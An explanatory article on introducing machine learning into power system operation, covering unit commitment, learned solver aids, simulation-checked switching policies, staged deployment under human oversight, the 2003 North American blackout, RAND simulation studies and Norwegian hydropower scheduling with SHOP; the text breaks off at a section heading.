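# AI in power production and grid control: gradual introduction under human oversight

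## How a power system is run and where AI enters

An electric power system consists of power stations, a transmission grid that carries their output over long distances, distribution networks that deliver it locally, and customers. For decades, the companies that run these parts have used computer programs to work out the cheapest plan for the next day and computerized devices to disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second. More recently they have begun to add machine learning, which consists of methods that fit a model to data. They use it mostly for forecasts and advice, but in a few places a tool acts by itself while a person watches. The harm a wrong output can do depends largely on where it enters the chain of decisions that runs the grid.

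### Keeping supply and demand equal

Wires store practically no energy, so generators, batteries or reservoir turbines have to supply power at the moment customers draw it. In an alternating-current grid, the large generators all turn in step, at a speed that corresponds to 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. If customers draw more power than the turbines deliver to the generators, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency falls across the whole grid. If customers draw less, the frequency rises. Small deviations happen all the time, but a large one makes protective equipment disconnect generators or customers. Disconnecting a generator during a shortage deepens the shortage, which is one way a blackout spreads.

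Producers own the power stations and decide what to offer, at what price, and when to take a machine out for repair. The system operator keeps the grid balanced and within its limits. One such operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), handles about 1,250 generating units with more than 142.6 gigawatts of capacity and manages the flow of power to over 27 million customers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). In the large US markets, the system operator collects offers and computes which plants will run. In much of Europe, producers schedule their own plants to match what they have sold, and the system operator makes any remaining corrections. So, depending on the country, a producer or the system operator may run the same calculations.

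The system operator's control room is staffed around the clock. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists the tools the staff depend on. A supervisory control and data acquisition system (SCADA) collects measurements and sends out switching commands. Automatic generation control adjusts the output of running generators to hold the frequency and the agreed exchanges with neighbours. A state estimator turns patchy measurements into one consistent picture of the grid, and contingency analysis uses that picture to compute what would happen if a line or generator failed.

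### From next year's outages to the present minute

In the North American planning sequence that Cassiadoro and colleagues describe, engineers run seasonal studies up to a year ahead, outage studies up to 45 days ahead, and then week-ahead, next-day and look-ahead studies. The standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) also require a fresh real-time assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes. Most information about weather and breakdowns becomes available only as real time approaches.

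Grid operators make two main decisions about power stations. In unit commitment, they decide which generating units will be on in each hour ahead. In dispatch, they decide how much each running unit produces. The decisions are separate because a large thermal unit takes hours to start, cannot run below a minimum output, changes its output only gradually, and must stay on or off for some hours after it switches. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) matches demand forecasts 12 to 24 hours ahead to the day-ahead market, 4 to 6 hours ahead to unit commitment, and one hour ahead to real-time dispatch. Many operators make a first commitment the day before.

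Both decisions come out of an optimisation model, a mathematical program that finds the cheapest plan satisfying stated constraints. Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, give a typical version. The model adds up production cost and start-up cost over all units and hours, plus a heavy penalty for demand that nobody serves, and looks for the smallest total. For each unit and hour a variable *u* is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and the output *p* has to satisfy

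*Pmin* × *u* ≤ *p* ≤ *Pmax* × *u*

so a unit that is off produces nothing and a unit that is on cannot idle below its minimum. The yes-or-no variables make the problem hard. Their benchmark has 51 thermal units and 72 hours, which gives 3,672 on-off decisions, many of them tied to each other. Commercial solvers (the software that searches for the best plan) cope well with problems of this size. Their drawback is time, because wind and solar power force planners to recompute schedules more often. Once all the *u* values are fixed, what remains is a much easier calculation.

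### A dispatch example

In this example, a system operator has two power stations available for one hour. Station A is already running, can produce 150 to 400 megawatts (MW) and costs $30 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Station B can produce 20 to 200 MW at $80 per MWh, but it costs $500 to start and needs several hours' notice. If power runs short in real time, the operator can buy balancing energy (power ordered up or down at short notice) at $200 per MWh. The numbers are invented, but the structure follows *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment* (Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth, 2025), which models an operator that uses a forecast to decide the day before which units to run, then pays to correct the plan once real demand appears.

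| Forecast | Actual demand | What happens | Cost | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380 MW | 380 MW | A runs alone at 380 | $11,400 | none |
| 430 MW | 430 MW | A at 400, B at 30 | $14,900 | none |
| 380 MW | 430 MW | A at 400, B is off, 30 MW bought at short notice | $18,000 | $3,100 |
| 430 MW | 380 MW | B is on and cannot go below 20, A at 360 | $12,900 | $1,500 |

Both forecasts in the lower rows miss by 50 MW, but the low one costs about twice as much. It would cost far more if nobody had power to sell at short notice, because the operator would have to cut off 30 MW of customers. Pramita and O'Sullivan's benchmark sets a penalty of $12,533 per MWh of unserved energy, so that hour's shortage would count as roughly $376,000.

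Because of this lopsidedness, a less accurate forecast can produce a cheaper plan. Suppose demand will be 380 MW with a probability of 60% and 430 MW with a probability of 40%. The average is 400 MW, which A can just cover, so a planner who uses the average leaves B off and pays $14,040 on average. A planner who deliberately forecasts slightly more, say 410 MW, starts B and pays $13,700. Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth build on this by tuning forecasts according to the cost of the decisions that follow, and they accept some bias in return.

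### The N-1 rule and congestion

The example so far has ignored the grid. Suppose station B is in the city and station A is far away, connected to the city by two identical lines that can each carry 300 MW. Together the lines could carry 600 MW, but the N-1 rule requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. If one line fails, the other has to carry the whole flow, so A may send only 300 MW. (In practice the limit is somewhat higher, because operators usually allow equipment a higher emergency rating for a short time after a failure.) With demand at 430 MW, B has to produce the other 130 MW, and supplying the city for an hour costs $19,900 instead of $14,900.

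The $5,000 is the cost of congestion, which occurs when power flows would exceed what a line or transformer may carry. Cassiadoro and colleagues name three remedies: changing what the generators produce (as just happened with A and B), reconfiguring the grid, or adjusting demand. Reconfiguring the grid, also called a topological action, means switching a line or switching inside a substation to redirect power flows. It burns next to no extra fuel, and Cassiadoro and colleagues consider it underused because the usual control-room tools do not search for such options. The search is not easy, since even a small test grid can offer a large number of possible switching actions (*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, 2026).

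### Automation that is not AI

Grids used automation long before machine learning. A protection relay measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker when they cross a set threshold. Automatic generation control follows a formula. A remedial action scheme carries out a prepared response, such as shutting down a certain generator when a certain line fails. All of these act without waiting for an operator's approval, often faster than a person could react.

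Legal definitions do not always separate conventional automation from AI. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, starts from the definition in US law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Read literally, that might include an ordinary unit commitment program. It is more useful to distinguish systems by where their behaviour comes from. An engineer chooses a relay's threshold and can work out in advance how it will respond to any current. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, and engineers can mostly only test it on sample cases. Those tests are least informative about conditions missing from the data, which for a grid are the emergencies.

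Machine learning can join an optimisation model or a grid simulation in three ways, and each has its own manner of going wrong.

### A forecast feeds the optimisation model

In the most conservative arrangement, a learned model predicts demand, wind or solar output, or the water flowing into a reservoir (as in Norwegian hydropower scheduling), and the optimisation model uses the prediction like any other input. Much of the appeal is that nothing else changes. Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth doubt that grid operators will soon adopt planning methods that handle uncertainty explicitly, whereas a better forecast fits into the process they already have.

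The optimisation model enforces the machines' limits whatever forecast it receives, so even with a wrong forecast it won't schedule a unit to start faster than it can or run below its minimum. But the plan balances supply and demand, and keeps lines within their limits, only for the predicted demand. If the forecast is wrong, an imbalance appears within hours that reserves and balancing energy have to correct, and operators can calculate its cost afterwards, as in the table above. A slow drift is harder to see. Stewart and colleagues give the example of a load forecast that becomes biased as customers electrify and needs retraining before the errors accumulate.

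### A learned model speeds up or steers the solver

Planners solve nearly the same commitment problem again and again with new data, so a model can learn from past solutions. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, held a competition on this in 2025, with a simplified model of the Irish system as its test case. *Learning to Fix* (Fritz, Makrides and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning approach. A classifier estimates, for each unit and each hour, the probability that the best plan has the unit on. The method fixes the unit as on if that probability is above an upper threshold and as off if it is below a lower one, and it leaves the cases in between for the solver to decide. The thresholds differ from generator to generator, with a wider gap between them where a wrong guess could be more expensive. In the version tuned to tolerate 1% extra cost, the solver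 ran 20.8 times faster on average, at a mean cost 0.48% above the optimum, and 99.81% of the test cases had a feasible plan.

The solver is still needed because a neural network's schedules often break operating rules. *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment* (Za'ter, Van Boven and colleagues, 2026), by a team that came fourth in the same competition, describes a network that predicted the on-off decisions with 98% accuracy. With 3,672 decisions per schedule, that leaves about 73 mistakes, and a single one can break a rule on minimum running time. Only 31.6% of the raw schedules were feasible. After a repair step and a final pass through the solver, all the schedules were feasible, at a median cost within 0.1% of the solver working alone and in under 2% of its time.

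Pramita and O'Sullivan tried reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. Agents trained from scratch switched on about twice as many units as the optimal plan, and their plans cost 39 to 64% more. A simple rule that starts the cheapest units first produced plans that cost only 1.6 to 7% more than the optimum, or 10 to 24% more when the cost of unserved demand was included. They suggest that the agents kept spare units on because the random actions they tried during training sometimes switched off a unit the system needed. An agent that first imitated good plans and then trained cautiously did much better. When it set only the decisions it was confident about and left the rest to the solver, the solver ran 3.8 to 8.5 times faster and the plans cost 0.10 to 0.25% more than the best known.

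A wrongly fixed decision can make the problem impossible to solve. The solver then reports that no plan exists, and the operator can rerun it without the fixed decisions, losing only time. If the model allows unserved demand at a penalty, the same mistake may instead appear as a planned shortage with an absurdly high price. A wrongly fixed decision can also produce a valid plan that costs too much, which is harder to notice. *Structure-Aware Commitment Reduction for Network-Constrained Unit Commitment with Solver-Preserving Guarantees* (2026) states that once some decisions are fixed, the solver certifies the best plan only among those that remain. To find better plans that were ruled out, someone has to rerun the full problem occasionally and compare the results.

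A less restrictive option gives the solver the prediction as a starting point and leaves every decision open. In principle, a bad prediction then only slows the solver down. But in Za'ter and colleagues' tests, this produced feasible schedules in only 77.6% of cases when they skipped the repair step, so a given piece of software may not behave as the principle suggests.

Every plan the solver returns satisfies the constraints in the optimisation model, however poor the learned part is. That guarantee doesn't cover anything the model leaves out. All three competition studies treat the grid as a single point with no lines, so they don't account for congestion or the N-1 rule. Za'ter and colleagues also assume perfect forecasts, as do Pramita and O'Sullivan.

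### A learned policy proposes and a simulation checks

There are too many possible switching actions to list, so researchers often have a learned policy suggest one and test it in a physics simulation before it is carried out. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control in Power Grids* (2026) mentions many methods that test candidate actions this way. Stewart and colleagues describe the same approach for dispatch, in which a neural network quickly proposes a control action and a physics-based check verifies it. Without the check, a network that only imitates the optimisation model's answers is not guaranteed to satisfy any of that model's constraints.

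*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a way to check an AI policy's actions before they take effect. At each step the policy proposes an action, and a simulator computes the loading of every line one step ahead, as a fraction of its limit. If any value exceeds 1, the program rejects the action and looks among a small set of prepared alternatives for the safe one that changes least. On a small simulated grid, in runs of at most 200 steps, the policy lasted 164 steps on average alone and 188 with the check. Random actions with a check lasted 102. The check helped the policy, but it could not run the grid by itself, and even the combination sometimes failed.

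Safety under this design still depends partly on how good the policy is, although Malik calls it independent of that. The check covers only the limits it computes, one step or a short horizon ahead, on a model of the grid. It does not repeat the calculation for the loss of each element, so an action can pass and still leave the grid in breach of the N-1 rule. The model may also be wrong. Cassiadoro and colleagues describe an incident in Europe in which a switch joining two halves of a substation opened, several lines overloaded, and the grid split into two islands within 20 seconds. Engineers knew of this type of failure, but the simplified grid models used for system studies did not represent such switches, so the studies did not cover it. A learned policy with a check based on those models would have had the same gap.

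Each error that the simulator catches leads to a veto. Operators can count these vetoes, and a rising number suggests that the policy no longer fits the grid. If the simulator misses an error, it shows up on the real grid as an overload or a tripped line.

### Four stages of introduction

Operators usually hand authority to a new tool gradually, in four stages. Developers first test the tool on past data. In shadow mode, it runs on live data, but nobody acts on its output. In advisory mode, it proposes actions and a person decides and acts. In supervised automatic mode, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Swissgrid, the Swiss system operator, activates balancing energy this way. Stewart and colleagues recommend much the same order. They would run the tool in parallel with human decisions for some months, then have it make recommendations that people approve, and let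 it operate specific functions automatically only after it has met clear criteria. They also want oversight to depend on the consequences, so a program that writes outage messages to customers can run unattended, but one that controls a transmission breaker should not.

Before a tool moves beyond testing on past data, it should beat the current method on days not used in its training, including days with storms and equipment failures. It should also beat a simple rule, a test that Pramita and O'Sullivan's first agents would have failed badly. Its worst results should be checked as well as its average. When Pramita and O'Sullivan compared two policies that fixed the same number of decisions, the worst plan from one cost 1.1% too much, while the worst from the other cost 8.9% too much.

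Shadow mode exposes a tool to problems that an archive lacks, such as sensors that drop out and data that arrive late. It suits forecasts particularly well, because they can be checked against actual demand a few hours later. A proposed switching action can't be checked this way, because the operators did something else, so its effect must again be estimated in a simulator. A few months without problems in shadow mode are therefore decent evidence for a forecasting tool but weaker evidence for one that proposes actions. Before staff rely on the advice, the operator also needs proof that the tool stays available. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that a tool that feeds real-time assessments falls under NERC's compliance rules, and that an outage of more than 30 minutes may require the operator to report itself.

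The move from advice to automatic action needs the most evidence. How often staff catch bad proposals is a better measure than how often they accept proposals, and an operator can test it by planting bad proposals in a training simulator. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias), so high acceptance may mean either that the advice is good or that staff have stopped checking it. Stewart and colleagues offer 99% correct recommendations as an example of a success criterion, but a tool that makes a proposal every five minutes could meet it and still make about three wrong ones a day. A 99% success rate on ordinary days is also weak evidence of how the tool will perform in a rare emergency. Even 300 proposals in a row without an error are only just enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%, and only for conditions like those in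 which the tool made them.

Even an accurate tool needs safeguards when it operates automatically. Stewart and colleagues call for a manual override, a fallback to conventional control when the tool's confidence is low or its output leaves the normal range, and a simple rule-based checker that can stop an action before it takes effect. Human supervision is effective only if staff rehearse the fallback and the tool acts slowly enough for a person to step in. Models can also become outdated, so Stewart and colleagues advise operators to revalidate them periodically and after major changes to the grid. It would be sensible to return a retrained model to shadow mode for a while, since it may behave differently from the version operators learned to trust.

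## Why grid operators move slowly: the 2003 blackout and a simulation of uneven adoption

Introducing a tool in four stages can take years. System operators accept the delay because a mistake in one control room can cut off power to people hundreds of kilometres away. The best-known example is the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which began in Ohio when control-room software failed and power lines tripped after touching trees. The software was conventional and involved no AI, but the way it failed is relevant to any tool that staff learn to rely on.

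### What a state estimator does

One of those programs was a state estimator. Meters on a grid are imprecise and some drop out, so their readings never quite agree. Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two lines carry it out, and the meters show 200 MW coming in and 120 and 86 MW going out. Those readings can't all be right. A state estimator looks for the flows that obey the physics and lie closest to the readings. Formally, it chooses the state *x* (the voltages across the grid) that minimises

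Σ [(*zᵢ* − *hᵢ*(*x*)) / *σᵢ*]²

where *zᵢ* is the reading of meter *i*, *hᵢ*(*x*) is the reading that the grid model predicts for it, and *σᵢ* is the meter's typical error. With three equally good meters, the answer is 202 MW in and 118 and 84 MW out. Contingency analysis then starts from this cleaned-up picture.

The grid model must have an accurate record of which lines are in service. If two identical lines run side by side and one trips, the meters might show 400 MW on one and zero on the other. If the model still lists both lines as working, their calculated flows must be equal, so the best fit is 200 MW on each, which is wrong by 200 MW at both meters. With a mismatch that large, the estimator can't produce the usable solution that contingency analysis needs as its starting point.

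### The afternoon of 14 August

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs what happened in the two control rooms that matter most here. One belonged to FirstEnergy, a utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. The other belonged to the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which monitored the reliability of a much larger region that included FirstEnergy.

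| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator stops producing usable results |
| 13:07 | An analyst has the tools working by hand but leaves the automatic runs switched off |
| 13:31 | A large generating unit near Cleveland, Eastlake 5, trips |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls and nobody notices |
| 14:41 | The server that hosts the alarms fails, and a backup takes over |
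| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | A 345-kilovolt line trips after touching a tree |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more 345-kilovolt lines trip the same way |
| 15:42 | FirstEnergy's operators tell the computer staff that the alarms are not working |
| 16:04 | MISO's state estimator is back in full automatic operation |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line trips and the failure starts to spread beyond Ohio |
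| 16:13 | Most of the affected area is dark |

MISO's estimator failed because its model still included a line in Indiana that had gone out of service. An analyst switched off the program's five-minute automatic runs while he looked for the fault, corrected it, and then forgot to switch them back on. By the time his colleagues noticed at about 14:40, another line had tripped in southern Ohio. The model still showed that line in service, and the estimator failed again. MISO's staff also believed the line was in service until they phoned PJM, the neighbouring system operator, at about 15:29.

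FirstEnergy's alarm program was supposed to alert operators with sounds and on-screen messages whenever equipment left its normal range. After 14:14 it sent nothing, and the operators took the silence to mean that the grid was fine. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility called to ask about a line that had briefly tripped. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm or log entry for it, so they discounted the report. More calls followed from other control rooms and a power plant, and the operators judged these against outdated screens too.

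The backup received the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages alerted the computer staff when the servers went down. The staff restarted the servers by 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but they did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving again.

The three lines touched trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too close. They were carrying about 44%, 88% and 93% of their ratings when they failed, so none was overloaded. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, which heated up and sagged, and smaller lines around Akron began to fail. A relay on the Sammis–Star line then reacted to heavy flow and low voltage as if they were a short circuit and disconnected the line. Power surged along other routes around Lake Erie, relays disconnected more lines, and over 500 generating units shut down. The Task Force's *Interim Report*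 (2003) puts the loss at 61,800 MW of load in an area with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

The investigators calculated that FirstEnergy could probably have prevented the spread by cutting off 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron, about 2.4% of what was eventually lost, before the Sammis–Star line tripped. Its operators had the authority to do this but didn't know it was necessary. The alarm failure was one of several causes, and the blackout might not have happened if the trees had been trimmed. ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) quotes the Task Force as calling the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier outages.

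### A duty to watch the alarms

An alarm system that reports only problems is silent both when nothing is wrong and when it has failed, so operators need a separate signal to tell them whether it is working. Requirement R4 of NERC's reliability standard *TOP-010-1(i)* now requires every organisation that operates a transmission grid or balances supply and demand to have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies control-room staff when the alarm processor fails. These organisations must also be able to prove this to auditors, for instance with operator logs or system specifications. NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* places the same duty on reliability coordinators, the role MISO had in 2003.

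NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors as examples. In a typical heartbeat monitor, the alarm program sends a short signal every few seconds, and a second program warns the staff if the signal stops. NERC allows the monitor to be part of the real-time monitoring system or separate from it. The events at FirstEnergy are a good reason to keep it separate, because one stalled program brought down two servers in turn.

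A heartbeat shows that a program is running but doesn't show whether its output is right. MISO's estimator, for example, ran but could not match its model to the grid. For analyses that feed real-time assessments, NERC therefore also requires a procedure for showing operators the quality of the results, and it suggests criteria such as the mismatch with real-time data.

Learned tools need both kinds of check, and the quality check is harder to design for them. A state estimator that has the wrong status for a line produces a large mismatch, but a neural network that forecasts demand will still produce a plausible number from a frozen temperature reading. Somebody has to compare its forecasts with actual demand, and its inputs with what the sensors should be showing.

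### The argument for going slowly

The blackout supports gradual introduction partly because it harmed people outside the company that took the risk. FirstEnergy saved some money on tree trimming, and people in New York and Ontario lost power. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will accept more risk from a new tool than its neighbours would want. Requiring evidence before each increase in the tool's authority is one way to protect those neighbours.

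Keeping the old method running beside the new one also has practical benefits. If the two disagree, staff have a reason to look, even when the new tool reports no fault. And if the new tool has to be switched off, staff still know how to work without it.

Time alone is of limited use. A tool could run in shadow mode for a year without a single day like 14 August 2003, and a second year might add little. Slow introduction helps if operators use the time to test the tool on simulated emergencies, cut off its inputs on purpose and practise working without it.

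The blackout also suggests that leaving decisions to people is not enough to keep the grid safe. FirstEnergy's operators were making the decisions, but with stale information. Concerns about automation bias usually focus on bad advice, but these operators trusted the absence of alarms over what people were telling them on the phone. Having an operator approve an AI tool's proposals is an effective safeguard only if the operator judges them partly on information from outside the tool.

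Delay also has drawbacks. *AI for the Grid*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicts that AI tools will help grid operators and utilities cut costs and improve performance as demand from data centres grows. Better tools might well have helped in 2003, when FirstEnergy's operators had nearly an hour between the first line failure and the cascade. It therefore matters how large the benefits are and whether they come from the uses that would put the grid at risk.

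### AI during a cold week in Europe

RAND, a US research organisation, has studied both the benefits and the risks of AI in power systems. *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda et al., 2024) reviewed existing applications and estimated the effect of several using PyPSA, an open-source model of power systems. A RAND article reports the results for a very cold week in Europe, when heating demand strained the grid.

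| AI application | Energy reserves | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Load reduction: adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings | More than doubled | Average costs fell by around 10% |
| Load shifting: moves consumption, such as a washing machine's, to cheaper hours | Improved, with fewer sharp swings in demand | Little effect on prices |
| Automatic control of wind turbines | Not given | Almost no savings |

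Both applications that helped are on the customer's side of the electricity meter. Van Soest and colleagues found no evidence that applications on the grid's side were effective, although they say their method may be the reason. They also found that combining applications did not necessarily improve energy security in every respect.

This is encouraging for AI in buildings but provides little evidence about AI in control rooms. A thermostat program that fails in one office block wastes some energy or leaves people cold, with almost no effect on the grid. If the same program ran in a million buildings, an update that made them all switch on together could have a much larger effect. A model like PyPSA calculates how a power system would run given what the modeller assumes the AI achieves. The cold-week figures are therefore best read as an estimate of the benefit of a working tool, since the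 model can't show how often the tool would fail.

### A game with unequally equipped players

A second RAND study examines the effects of AI spreading among companies that share a grid. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley et al., 2025), a working paper without formal peer review, adapts an existing game-theory model. Its players, called "operators", are power producers, which decide how much to generate, and load aggregators, companies that decide how much consumption to take on for groups of customers. The term does not refer here to control-room staff or system operators.

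Producers want low costs and aggregators want the benefits of consumption, and all of them pay a heavy penalty when total supply and demand differ. Tapia and colleagues measure the state of the whole grid by

Φ = benefits of consumption − costs of generation − *λ* × |imbalance|

with *λ* large enough that an imbalance matters to everyone. A perfect plan would bring Φ close to zero, and worse plans give larger negative values.

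At each step, the program cuts some players off from communication at random and picks one player to reconsider its choice. If that player is still connected, it chooses action *a* with probability

Pr(*a*) = exp(*T* × *u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*T* × *u*(*a′*))

where *u* is the player's payoff and the sum runs over all the actions open to it. Better actions are more likely, but bad ones remain possible. With two actions worth 3 and 1 and *T* = 1, the player picks the worse one about 12% of the time. With *T* = 3, that falls to about 0.25%.

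Tapia and colleagues gave some players AI in the form of one of four advantages:

- a wider menu, so that the player considers every possible action while players without AI consider only those close to their current one;
- more frequent turns, to represent faster decisions;
- half the risk of losing communication;
- a higher *T*, so that the player picks the best action more reliably.

For the wider menu, the researchers tried one, three, six, ten and twelve AI users of each type, as well as six among only the producers or only the aggregators. They ran each setting 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run. RAND's article refers to thousands of simulations, but the settings in the working paper add up to roughly 1,500 runs.

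Only the wider menu caused trouble, and the outcome depended on how many players had it. The other three advantages led to a stable result at every level of adoption.

| Who has the full menu | What happened | Value of Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Steady rise to a stable, middling result | About −970,000 |
| One or three players of each type | Best results, though a single pair of AI users got there very slowly | About −15,000 on average |
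| Ten or twelve of each type | Fast rise, then a growing number of runs fell away | Toward −4.5 million in runs that fell |
| Everybody (the original model) | Some runs came close to zero, but most that started to slip kept falling | About −4.5 million in runs that fell |

In the original model, no run that reached the bottom level climbed back. The size of the mistakes explains why. If a producer generating 300 MW can change its output by only 10 MW at a time, the next player can easily make up for a bad choice. A producer with the full menu might cut its output by 200 MW in one step. The next player may be unable to compensate, because its own range is too small or because it is an aggregator with limited load to shed, and it may also make a large mistake. Players with narrow menus act as a buffer that shrinks as AI spreads.

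It isn't clear where performance begins to fall. Tapia and colleagues list three AI users of each type in the settings for the quick and stable case, but their discussion gives it six. Depending on which figure is right, the decline starts at either six or ten of each type. They also leave out the total number of players, so readers can't convert these counts into a share of the market. They write that the grid reaches its best state only while AI users are in the minority, which seems to conflict with their own original model, where some runs reached that state with everybody using the full menu. They probably mean that the grid stays in its best state only while AI users are in the minority, since those runs did not reliably stay there.

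### Does caution in each company protect the grid?

The simulated grid became unstable when too many players could make large moves and sometimes made bad ones. Unevenness alone doesn't explain this, because the most uneven grids, with a few AI users among many players without AI, did best, and a grid where everybody had the full menu of actions was also unstable. RAND's article attributes the decline to operators without AI struggling to make sense of the unexpected moves of those with it, but the game doesn't model understanding or confusion. Players without AI know the value of every nearby action and can't choose any beyond those.

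Relying on gradual introduction inside each company is still open to a serious objection, because it may miss problems that appear only with wide adoption. A producer could test a tool on past data, run it in shadow mode, let staff approve its proposals for a year and find nothing wrong. But that evidence would come from a time when few others used such tools, which is when the grid performs best in the game. If ten producers do the same, each can meet its criteria in good faith and the combination can still be unstable. Tapia and colleagues warn that early successes may hide problems of this kind.

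The objection is a reason to have somebody with a view of the whole grid test combinations of tools, and to base a company's permission to automate on more than its own record. It is not a reason to move faster, because if everybody adopted such tools at once, the grid would reach the unstable state sooner and operators would have less experience when it did.

Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, limits on the actions an AI tool may take, and keeping AI to less critical parts of the grid. In their game, limiting every player to small moves prevented the collapse, but the result was far below the best one. They suggest that a somewhat wider limit might recover part of the loss, but they did not test it. Limiting the size of each step is attractive in practice because an engineer can enforce the limit outside the learned model. However, it could prevent the right response in an emergency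 like that of 2003, which required a large, sudden action.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

The game shows that players who each follow a sensible rule can damage a shared system when enough of them gain more freedom, through a mechanism that others can check. It cannot be used to estimate how many AI users would make a real grid unstable, or how likely that is to happen.

One reason is that Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the model they started from. Their version has a high state near zero that the original study did not report, and the decline they describe is a fall from that state. They suggest that the lower level may be the game's natural equilibrium, in which case the gap is what economists call the price of anarchy, the loss from letting everyone decide alone. They say it may instead result from their particular starting conditions and parameters.

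The game also leaves out most of what protects a grid. Real turbines change their output gradually, automatic generation control corrects small imbalances within seconds to minutes, and a system operator can order balancing energy or overrule a producer's plan. All of these would limit the effect of a bad move. In other ways, the game understates the risk. It has no transmission lines that can overload, so it could not reproduce the 2003 cascade, and its players make mistakes independently. If many companies bought forecasts or bidding software from the same supplier, one flaw could push them all in the same direction.

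The simulation represents AI as a wider set of options, which doesn't make a player better at avoiding bad ones. Tapia and colleagues tested making fewer mistakes as a separate advantage and found no decline. Their main experiments don't cover a tool with both advantages, which is what a supplier would promise. Such a tool might eliminate the declines or only make them rarer.

A better test would examine the same question with a detailed grid model that includes line limits, reserves and the tools companies actually use. A system operator or regulator would first have to know which companies use which tools. Van Soest and colleagues ask energy companies to tell regulators in good faith about the AI they intend to deploy, and regulators to provide sandboxes where companies can try applications before connecting them to the grid. RAND's article goes further and says regulators should require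 companies to report any use of AI in the electric system.

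## Hydropower scheduling in Norway: machine learning around an optimisation model

Norwegian hydropower producers plan their output with optimisation models. Researchers are now testing whether machine learning can make those models faster or help planners choose settings for them. The machine learning is used in planning, hours before any water reaches a turbine, so a mistake usually wastes money or computing time and rarely threatens the grid. Scheduling is therefore a comparatively safe place to start, although nearly all the evidence so far comes from tests on past data.

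### Water now or water later

Because a reservoir plant buys no fuel, its main cost is giving up the chance to use the water later, when the price may be higher. *How AI could squeeze more value from Norwegian hydropower*, an article from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes what planners weigh each day when they decide which units to run. They must respect the physical limits of each watercourse and environmental rules such as minimum flows in certain rivers. They also sell in several markets, some for energy and some for capacity that a plant holds in reserve, and a megawatt promised as reserve is not available for ordinary sale.

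Scheduling is also harder when reservoirs share a river. *Machine Learning for Hydropower Scheduling* (Bordin, Skjelbred and colleagues, 2020) describes the decisions as coupled in time, because water can be stored for later, and in space, because one plant's outflow feeds every plant below it. If the upper plant runs hard while a small reservoir below is full, water spills past the lower turbines without generating power. Planners therefore have to schedule the whole river together.

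Producers put a price on stored water so that they can compare using it now with saving it for later. *A gradient boosting approach for optimal selection of bidding strategies* (2020) defines this price, the water value, as the expected future value of one more kilowatt-hour in the reservoir. The basic rule is to produce when the market price is above the water value. The water value is low when the reservoir is nearly full, since an extra cubic metre may well spill, and high when it is nearly empty.

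Start-up costs complicate the rule. Suppose the water value is €40 per MWh, the price is €45, and a 100 MW unit costs €600 to start. Running for one hour earns €500 more than the water is worth, which doesn't cover the start-up cost, but running for two hours earns €1,000 more and does. A planner therefore has to consider adjacent hours together when deciding whether to run the unit.

### SHOP, the model most Nordic producers use

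No single model can cover both years of uncertain inflow and every turbine, so producers use a chain of models. SINTEF's *Hydropower production planning* lists EMPS for long-term scheduling and market analysis, ProdRisk for managing reservoirs over seasons and years, and SHOP (the Short-term Hydro Optimization Program) for the next week or two. The longer-term models supply the boundary conditions for the shorter-term ones. SHOP, for example, uses water values from the longer-term models, so it does not have to simulate the next winter. Most Nordic producers use the whole chain.

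In simplified form, SHOP looks for the plan that maximises

income from sales + Σ (water value × water left in each reservoir) − start-up costs

within the limits of the river and the machines. Without the middle term, the best plan would be to empty every reservoir by the end of the week.

Kong (2022), in *Integrating machine learning techniques into the decision-making process for hydro scheduling*, describes how SHOP schedules production. SHOP first estimates how the reservoir levels will move and solves a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers (here the on-off decisions). It then updates the levels and solves again until they stop changing. Next, it fixes the on-off decisions and repeats the procedure for the easier problem of how much each running unit should produce. The repetition is necessary because the energy in a cubic metre of water depends on how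 far it falls, which depends on the reservoir level and so on the plan itself.

### A unit that cannot run at 15 MW

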